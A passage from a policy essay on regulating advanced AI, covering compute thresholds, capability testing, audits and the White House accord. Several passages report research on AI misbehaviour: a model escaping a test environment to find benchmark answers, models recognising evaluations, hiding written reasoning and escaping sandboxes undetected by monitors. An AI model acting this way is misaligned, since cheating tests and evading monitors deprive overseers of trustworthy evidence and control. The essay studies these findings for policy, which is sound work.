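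A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

This test selects models by a dangerous ability, which is much closer to the harm than a user's nationality. It still cannot distinguish a defender from an attacker using the same model. The test might also lead to more regulation. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a workable compulsory system would need a government benchmark, even though the executive order rejects compulsion. Better measurement would then help the government move from no rule to a targeted one.

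Critics on the left and right argue that the United States already has licensing in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, points out that officials decided who could use Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 and when OpenAI could release its model widely. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the executive order as involuntary approval under another name.

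Their best evidence came in July, when a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer can legally decline to join the framework, but it then risks an order like the one Anthropic received. The strength of that threat depends partly on whether courts would accept that using a model is an export.

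Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had finished the framework by its August deadline but had not disclosed its contents. In September, groups on the left and right called for its publication. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had seen the framework, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The text was still secret in mid-October, two weeks after the White House signed a broader accord with AI companies. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unclear which models the framework covered.

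## Compute thresholds and capability tests for AI models

The White House has not published the test that selects models for its framework. Lawmakers in Brussels, California and New York instead chose a public cut-off, called a compute threshold, based on how much computation a developer used to train a model. Training computation is a proxy for the harm a model could do.

### Why the laws count operations

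Before training a model, developers can estimate how many arithmetic operations it will take. A common rule of thumb for language models is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

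| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Over $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
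| In force | Since August 2025 for these models | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

Llama 3.1's training compute is nearly four times the European threshold but well under the American one. As the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the two state laws use revenue only to define a "large" frontier developer. Under SB 53, a smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 operations must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it does not have to write a safety framework.

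Training computation has practical advantages as a legal test. It is a single number, it leaves traces in chip purchases and electricity bills, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. A capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, cannot be run until the model exists. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) add that a regulator can write rules about hiring for a program that only does hiring, but a general-purpose model is used for children's stories, legal drafts and computer code, which share only technical features such as model size and training computation.

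The AI Act also has ways to correct for models that the threshold misclassifies. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, if the model's abilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. It can consider benchmark results, training data and the number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology develops. California's law is more rigid. A state department must recommend updates every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

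### Where the count goes wrong

A fixed compute threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models as chips get cheaper. When EU negotiators settled on 10^25 operations in late 2023, very few models exceeded it. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. Llama 3.1 is still above the threshold, although many newer models are more capable. The burden of the 40-bit limit on encryption exports similarly changed each year, even though its wording stayed the same.

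The threshold also misses capable models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1. DeepSeek still reported that V3 did better than Llama 3.1 on most benchmarks.

Developers can improve a model cheaply after its main training. DeepSeek trained V3 further to reason through problems step by step and released the result as R1. The score on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 39% to 80%, and DeepSeek put the cost of the extra training at about $294,000. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues surveyed such improvements, including better prompts and access to tools. They estimated that most improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, though they usually cost less than 1% as much as the original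 training.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is its earlier K3 model with much more of this later training, according to Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. SB 53 and the AI Act both count later training towards a model's total compute, but if K3 was already above a threshold, the extra training would not have changed the model's legal status.

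A developer can also distil a stronger model by training a small one on its answers. DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 samples, most of them generated by R1. One of the resulting models has only 7 billion parameters and took less than 10^24 operations in all, but it solved 55.5% of the same competition problems, against 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The example shows that a model may need little computation to acquire an ability that took a lot to develop the first time, although skill at mathematics is not dangerous in itself and a small model copies some skills better than others. The AI Act's recitals count the computation used to generate training data, but generating answers takes far less computation than training the model that produced them. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered distilled copies of frontier models if the copies cost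 more than $5 million to make.

General compute thresholds can also miss specialised models. Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations to train. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Officials can make compute a better proxy for danger by setting different thresholds for different kinds of model, even without a new way to detect danger.

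### A first filter with light duties

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter. They argued that regulators should use training compute to decide which models to examine more closely, but should not use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. A filter can be crude if a wrongly included developer loses little and a later check corrects the error.

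The American thresholds trigger light duties. Neither state law requires permission to release a model. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the law counts as large. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on having developers write and publish safety frameworks. The European duties are heavier, since developers must test their models and reduce the risks they find, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. But developers can still sell a model above the European threshold without prior approval.

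Wang and colleagues criticize this combination, calling rules aimed at general-purpose models "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", and would rather regulate particular uses. Their criticism applies better to harms that depend on context, such as discrimination in hiring, than to a model that could help someone build a weapon, because a person who wants to do that will not be running a business that a regulator can inspect.

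California's history suggests how the duties became so light. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which also set its threshold at 10^26 operations but would have made developers liable for some failures to prevent catastrophe. He objected that a rule based on size could miss small, specialised models that were just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills had moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. California kept the threshold, though it is a poor proxy, and reduced the burden on developers whose models exceed it. Glaeser and Shleifer's model omits this option because its government can choose only a ban, a finer rule or no rule.

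The second stage of the filter is still the difficult one, because the Commission can exempt a harmless model above its threshold, or designate a dangerous one below it, only if someone can show what the model can do.

### A biological test from start to finish

Anthropic's May 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 predates the models now on sale, but it is a useful example because the company published the baseline, the trigger and the margin of error. The trial measured "uplift", or how much better people perform with a model than without it.

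1. **The task.** Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders scored each plan against a list of the steps it would need to get right.
2. **The human baseline.** One group could use only the internet. Another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The first group scored 25% on average and the second 63%.
3. **The trigger.** Anthropic had estimated beforehand that a fivefold improvement would add significant risk, and that a 2.8-fold improvement or less would keep the risk acceptable.
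4. **The result.** Dividing 63 by 25 gives an uplift of about 2.5, just inside the acceptable range.

However, each average had a margin of 13 percentage points. If the true averages were 38% for the internet group and 50% for the Claude group, the uplift was only 1.3. If they were 12% and 76%, it was 6.3. Both errors are unlikely to be that large at once, but the range runs from almost no effect to well above the threshold. The trial's central result was below the threshold, but Anthropic also considered other tests and decided that it could not rule out the risk. It therefore released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

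A good written plan also doesn't mean that someone could carry it out. Active Site, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of what a novice could do with today's models. But it does show that a written test can exaggerate practical danger, which only a slow and expensive experiment revealed.

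### How much depends on the tester

A model's score also depends on the tools and software testers give it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested advanced models since November 2023, published its results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In its summary, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the industry association techUK stresses that the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps remains a key factor in what the model can do. Models that could search or run code were increasingly useful for parts of biological design. A tester who leaves out those tools may judge a model safe even though a determined user with more time and better software could use it to cause harm.

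Making tests realistic can be dangerous. AISI gave AI agents internet access in a hacking test because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents acted against real systems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, added live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, and resumed most of its work in the last week of September. These controls make the tests safer but may also make them less like a real attack.

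Sometimes a model gets a high score by cheating. Constantin recalls that in August Moonshot's K3 escaped a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online. A score obtained this way would have overstated the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, although the escape revealed a different ability.

Models can also often recognise a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed several models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for human readers. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, although recognition doesn't prove that it behaves differently during the test.

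A success on a capability test is therefore more reliable evidence than a failure. A model that completes a difficult attack without having seen the answer clearly has the ability to do it. If a model fails, it may lack the ability, but the testers may also have lacked the right tools, or the model may not have used its full ability. Capability tests are better at showing that a restriction is needed than that a regulator can safely lift one.

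### Detection can get worse

The claim about narrower rules depends on detection improving over time, but AISI's research suggests that for AI it may also get worse. Once an agent is in use, developers rely on monitoring, and they now commonly have a second AI model review the agent's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

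*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, cites the report's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. Monitoring a model's written reasoning reveals less when the model needs to write less of it. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts.

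In another test, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to limit what they could reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs.

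These results show what models can do when instructed, with safeguards switched off, and the report has no figures on how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), still treats monitors as a core way of stopping an agent before it does harm. But its *Technical primer* (2026), published the same day, describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood". A legislature that relaxed a rule because monitors worked well in 2025 might find that the same monitors work less well on the models of 2027.

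### The measurement trap

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay by Gasser and co-authors in Issues in Science and Technology, offers a general explanation for why tests lose their value. It starts from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that once people know how they will be judged, they work towards the measure instead of the goal behind it. Volkswagen's engineers, for instance, wrote software that recognised an emissions test and made the car run cleaner until the test was over.

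The essay argues that AI makes the problem worse, because a model can adapt to a test without anyone intending it. Training rewards whatever raises the score. Test questions also leak into training data, as OpenAI disclosed for GPT-4, and then nobody can tell how much of an improvement is real. Harder or secret tests help for a while, but Gasser and co-authors expect these to become less reliable too. They recommend using several measures that can be checked against one another, regularly reviewing whether each still tracks real harm, and letting every major evaluation expire unless someone revalidates it.

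A government tester who keeps the questions secret and never returns detailed scores gives the developer little to train on, so the claim that nothing prevents a model from adapting to an evaluation is probably overstated. This adaptation is also less of a problem for some tests than for others. A model that learns to pass a politeness test may be polite only in tests, but one that learns to find real software flaws has acquired that ability.

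If tests had expiry dates, a statute that names a test would need a default for the period between that test's expiry and its replacement. Lawmakers could let every model through or hold every model back, but neither default is narrow. An agency that can update its tests without new legislation avoids this gap, but it needs broader discretion.

### Restrictions on a single ability

Anthropic, which ran the biological trial, provides the best example of a narrow restriction that followed a capability test. Its stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company expected the model to refuse only a very narrow range of requests.

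A second tool, classifiers that check requests and answers, made this possible. The trial had compared people with and without a model, and could not distinguish a vaccine researcher's question from a terrorist's, as the classifiers did. In January 2025 Anthropic reported that a prototype had cut the success rate of automated attempts to bypass its safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. Without the classifiers, the company would have had to choose between a general release and a much more limited one.

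The example supports the claim, with two reservations. It is a company policy, which the company can change, not a law. The earlier policy was also less strict, so the test led to an added restriction rather than replacing a broad one. That July, OpenAI similarly added biological safeguards to its ChatGPT agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached OpenAI's danger level.

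Moonshot publishes its models' weights for anyone to download and run, so it cannot recall a model or check users' requests after release. It therefore took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro and removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. This was a narrower choice than withholding the weights from everyone.

| Model | Score on Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws |
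|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do. By its own figures it succeeded, since the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released one does not. Moonshot needed a test to know this, and the test measured the danger more precisely than Moonshot's method could remove it. The released model still solves almost nine-tenths as many tasks as the uncut one, probably because finding flaws takes the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted the model to do well. Someone who has the weights can also train the model further.

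Outside pressure may explain part of the decision. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the announcement to growing fears of AI-assisted hacking, and the White House had accused Moonshot in July of using banned chips. All the figures come from Moonshot.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three substantial proposals to regulate advanced AI models, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and would let the government block a dangerous model.

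| Proposal | Who would test models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government could block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block them |

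Supporters call two of these proposals targeted, but in different senses. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. This is targeting in the usual sense, and it requires someone to be able to recognise such a model. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Scott Franklin called the original FRONTIER Act targeted because it covered "only" the few companies building the most advanced models. Such a rule can still restrict everything those companies make.

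MONITOR shows how a better test can support a broader power. A licensing system keeps every advanced model, even a harmless one, off the market until an official approves it. Such a system would be hard to defend if officials had no way to decide which models to approve, so better tests make it more practical. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, or limit the inputs to their development. Computation is the most obvious input to limit, so the proposal that relies most on government testing might return to regulating computation as a proxy for capability.

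Evidence of danger also helped create demand for these powers. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the policy debate changed remarkably after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities in April. Trump administration officials had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months, but learning more about what a model could do led them from opposing regulation towards considering it. This move from no rule to some rule is possible in Glaeser and Shleifer's model when most uses are valuable.

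Some supporters start from the opposite premise, that tests are not good enough. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes independent verification, arguing for the FRONTIER Act because AI "is hard to measure" and changes faster than the law. He wants competing verifiers in place of fixed rules. Since he does not call for a ban, his argument suggests that poor detection does not always lead to blanket prohibitions.

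Approval before release would also depend on how many models officials could test. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology warns that a similar requirement would be effective only if the federal testing centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. A short-staffed centre could approve models without adequate testing or delay their release. The institute counts roughly five leading developers, so case-by-case judgement may be feasible, as it was for the bank regulator that Diver studied.

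Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft bill. It would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Registered evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's account of Politico's reporting, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft comes closer than any of the three bills to a narrow rule based on a test. It also serves Anthropic's interests, since the company had lost the use of two models to a government order in June. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*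 that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

Much of this disagreement is about who bears the risk when a test is inconclusive. An uplift of 2.5 that might really be 1.3 or 6.3 does not show that mass casualties are imminent, so under Anthropic's draft the model would probably go on sale. Under a licensing law, an official given the same numbers could refuse to approve the release until the developer ran a larger trial. A more precise test would make the two laws more likely to lead to the same decision.

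## Audits of AI developers and hiring software

In an audit, an outside party determines whether a developer or system meets stated requirements. An audit is needed to check whether a developer guards its model against theft or follows its own safety rules, because a capability test can show only what the model does.

An auditor needs access to records that outsiders don't see. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced models, received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report (METR, 2025). An auditor also needs a standard, because without one it can describe a company's practices but can't judge whether they pass. It must also be independent of the company, which would like a favourable report whether or not it deserves one.

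If audits could reliably separate careful developers from careless ones, a government could restrict only the careless ones. New York City has the longest experience with an AI rule based on audits.

### Measuring bias in hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that screens or scores people for jobs. An employer must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*). The employer picks the auditor, who works from records of past applicants or, if there are too few, from test data.

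The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose a program screens 800 applicants for interview:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 56 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black men | 200 | 56 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black women | 200 | 44 | 22% | 0.73 |

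The program selects 29% of all men and 25% of all women, a ratio of 0.86. It also selects 29% of white applicants and 25% of Black applicants. Black women's low selection rate appears only in the combined categories of race and sex, which the law also requires. If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit but sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.73 has complied and can keep using the software. The result might still help a rejected applicant sue under other laws.

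The ratio also misses other faults. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, points out that the audits cover only race and gender. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that settled a federal claim that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An audit under the city's law would not check for age discrimination. The ratio also doesn't measure whether software assesses applicants accurately, since a program that selected people at random would have impact ratios close to 1. *New Research* mentions a reporter who answered an AI interviewer entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English.

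### Who has to comply

The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly. The software's output must be the only criterion, count for more than any other criterion, or overrule a human's conclusion. An employer that lets recruiters weigh the software's score as they like can decide that the law does not apply, and nobody outside the company can easily check that decision.

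Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could find published results from only five companies. *Null Compliance* describes a more systematic search, in which 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have used no covered software, broken the law or put the audit where a job applicant would not find it. A missing audit is therefore not evidence of a violation, which is the problem the study's title refers to.

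Employers also had reasons not to publish their audit results. A poor ratio could help someone sue them, and they would be fined for not publishing only if the city noticed. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 per violation. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a year's fines could exceed half a million dollars.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the city's AI hiring law, and it received two in the law's first two years. Few applicants know that software rejected them, and when state auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The state comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

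The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors examined the same companies and found 17 possible violations the department had missed. If all 17 were real, the department had caught about 6% of the violations. The state auditors had no new technology, so much of the gap came from how carefully each group looked. The department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

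More careful reviews would help with employers that publish something inadequate, but less with those that publish nothing and say they are exempt. The city could require every large employer to declare whether it uses such software, which would at least make a false answer punishable. The rule has probably changed little for most employers. The city left this narrow rule in place and barely enforced it, whereas the claim would predict that poor detection would lead the city to ban hiring software.

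### Illinois and the developers' own frameworks

Regulators can identify the developers of the most advanced AI models far more easily, because there are few of them and they announce their products. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have no such requirement.

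The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of these models and follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. The software distributor Carahsoft adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days and sent to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

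The main weakness is that the auditor checks the developer against a safety framework the developer wrote itself. According to DLA Piper (2026), the audit covers the part of the law on safety frameworks, and the auditor must report whether the developer complied. If a developer promises to run one weak test before each release and does so, an auditor could report full compliance without deciding whether the test was any good. A stricter developer that missed one of its own deadlines might look worse. Local Law 144, by contrast, requires a measurement of the software itself but attaches no consequence to the result.

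A bad report does not stop a developer from selling its model. The attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, and publishing the report may embarrass the company or alarm its customers.

### The White House accord

The federal government has asked for audits without requiring them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checking that each company should have: internal controls on its models, a team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports and sees that problems are fixed.

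On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The White House calls these "minimum internal standards" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), so they may differ between companies. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

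Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they were so complex. He used the difficulty of inspection as an argument for letting companies police themselves. He had opposed new AI rules anyway, so the difficulty may have been a convenient reason.

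### Evaluators inside the companies

Two signatories had already begun to give outside researchers access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require redactions. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

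| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | What it may see | What becomes public | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employer | Hiring records or test data | Summary with impact ratios | Employer may keep using the software |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | All materials reasonably necessary | Summary and redacted report | Attorney general may seek penalties |
| White House accord | Developer | Not specified | No stated duty to publish | Board committee sees that it is fixed |
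| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Much of what an employee can | Conclusions, with redactions | Anthropic decides |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | Material within an agreed scope | Findings, with redactions and possible delay | OpenAI decides |

METR's first large report under the new arrangement shows what inside access can add. In August Anthropic had published a report saying that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR could also read a confidential version, which expressed more doubt. It gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's calculation that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. An outsider with only the public report could not have known how close to two the estimate was.

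But readers had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions about risk. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so METR had not settled the question even with full access.

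Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic announced its terms a month later. Giving up a veto over publication answers part of the criticism, but METR still cannot order changes as a bank supervisor can, only recommend them.

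### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark propose a way to give private auditors real authority. Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark is the Anthropic co-founder who had earlier proposed government monitoring with Whittlestone. Under their plan, the government sets the required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private firms devise ways of achieving them and apply for a licence to regulate. Every developer must hire a licensed regulator and follow its rules, but can choose which one. The government checks the regulators' results and withdraws the licence of any that fails.

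Officials would not need to understand every model. Specialist firms could tailor rules to each developer and revise them quickly, so the government would have less reason to impose one crude rule on all developers. Developers would have to take these rules seriously, because they could not operate without a regulator.

Developers may choose the most lenient regulator. The government can prevent this only if it notices when a regulator is lax, so it has to detect careless regulators as well as careless developers. Officials can compare car safety regulators within a year or two by counting accidents. That method doesn't work for AI-assisted biological attacks, because a careless regulator and a good one might both have perfect records until the first attack.

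A similar problem arises when a developer pays its own auditor, whoever holds the licence. Anthropic's October criteria for evaluators included having no equity in the company under evaluation and not depending on it financially. Yet a month earlier, Anthropic had chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and agreed to fund the work itself. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better but that neither was available yet.

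An experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, suggests that how auditors are paid strongly affects how truthfully they report. The factories had always hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just inside the legal limit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes what happened when some factories were instead assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid those auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment combined several changes, it does not show what independent payment would do alone. Rechecking also works better for measurements of chimney smoke than for judgements about a company's safety culture.

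AI auditors have no equivalent of the legal limit on smoke. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. According to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued during the Illinois debate that no credible system of independent AI auditors existed yet. The group has an interest in avoiding audits, but its argument has some merit because Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards in a field that has hardly any. The 2028 start date leaves some time to write them.

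### Whether passing an audit brings lighter rules

None of the American rules on advanced models lifts a restriction from developers that pass an audit. Such a rule would be the clearest support for the claim. In Illinois, a developer with a perfect report has the same duties the next year as one with a poor report, including another audit. The accord offers no exemption either. When the Commerce Department lifted its export order on Anthropic in June, it relied on the company's promises and the government's own evaluation.

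A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, was closer to Hadfield and Clark's idea. As introduced, it would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. Critics objected that victims could lose compensation because of an auditor's mistake. The bill did not pass that year.

A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation, for example by testing its system with simulated attacks. This gives companies a reason to look for problems, but the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to certify the result.

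The European Union's AI Act comes closest to lifting a restriction in response to an audit, though only for particular products and not for developers of general models. It requires certain biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, to pass an assessment before they go on sale. Developers that have followed official EU technical standards may carry out the assessment themselves, and others must use an outside body. Passing lifts the restriction on that product, but lawmakers wrote the restriction and the assessment into the same statute, so better audits did not narrow an existing rule.

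## Labels and detectors for AI-generated content

Unlike an auditor, who can read a company's records, a teacher who receives an essay or a voter who watches a campaign video usually has only the content. A provenance tool is a label, watermark, signed record or classifier that helps people establish whether AI made a piece of content. If better detection makes rules narrower, schools, publishers and legislatures should have moved from broad limits on AI towards targeted ones as these tools improved.

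Provenance tools identify where content came from, but the harm usually lies in cheating, deception or abuse. An AI-made picture of a handshake may mislead nobody, and a person can write a lie without any software. Even a tool that identified AI content perfectly would therefore detect only a proxy for harm.

### How the four tools work

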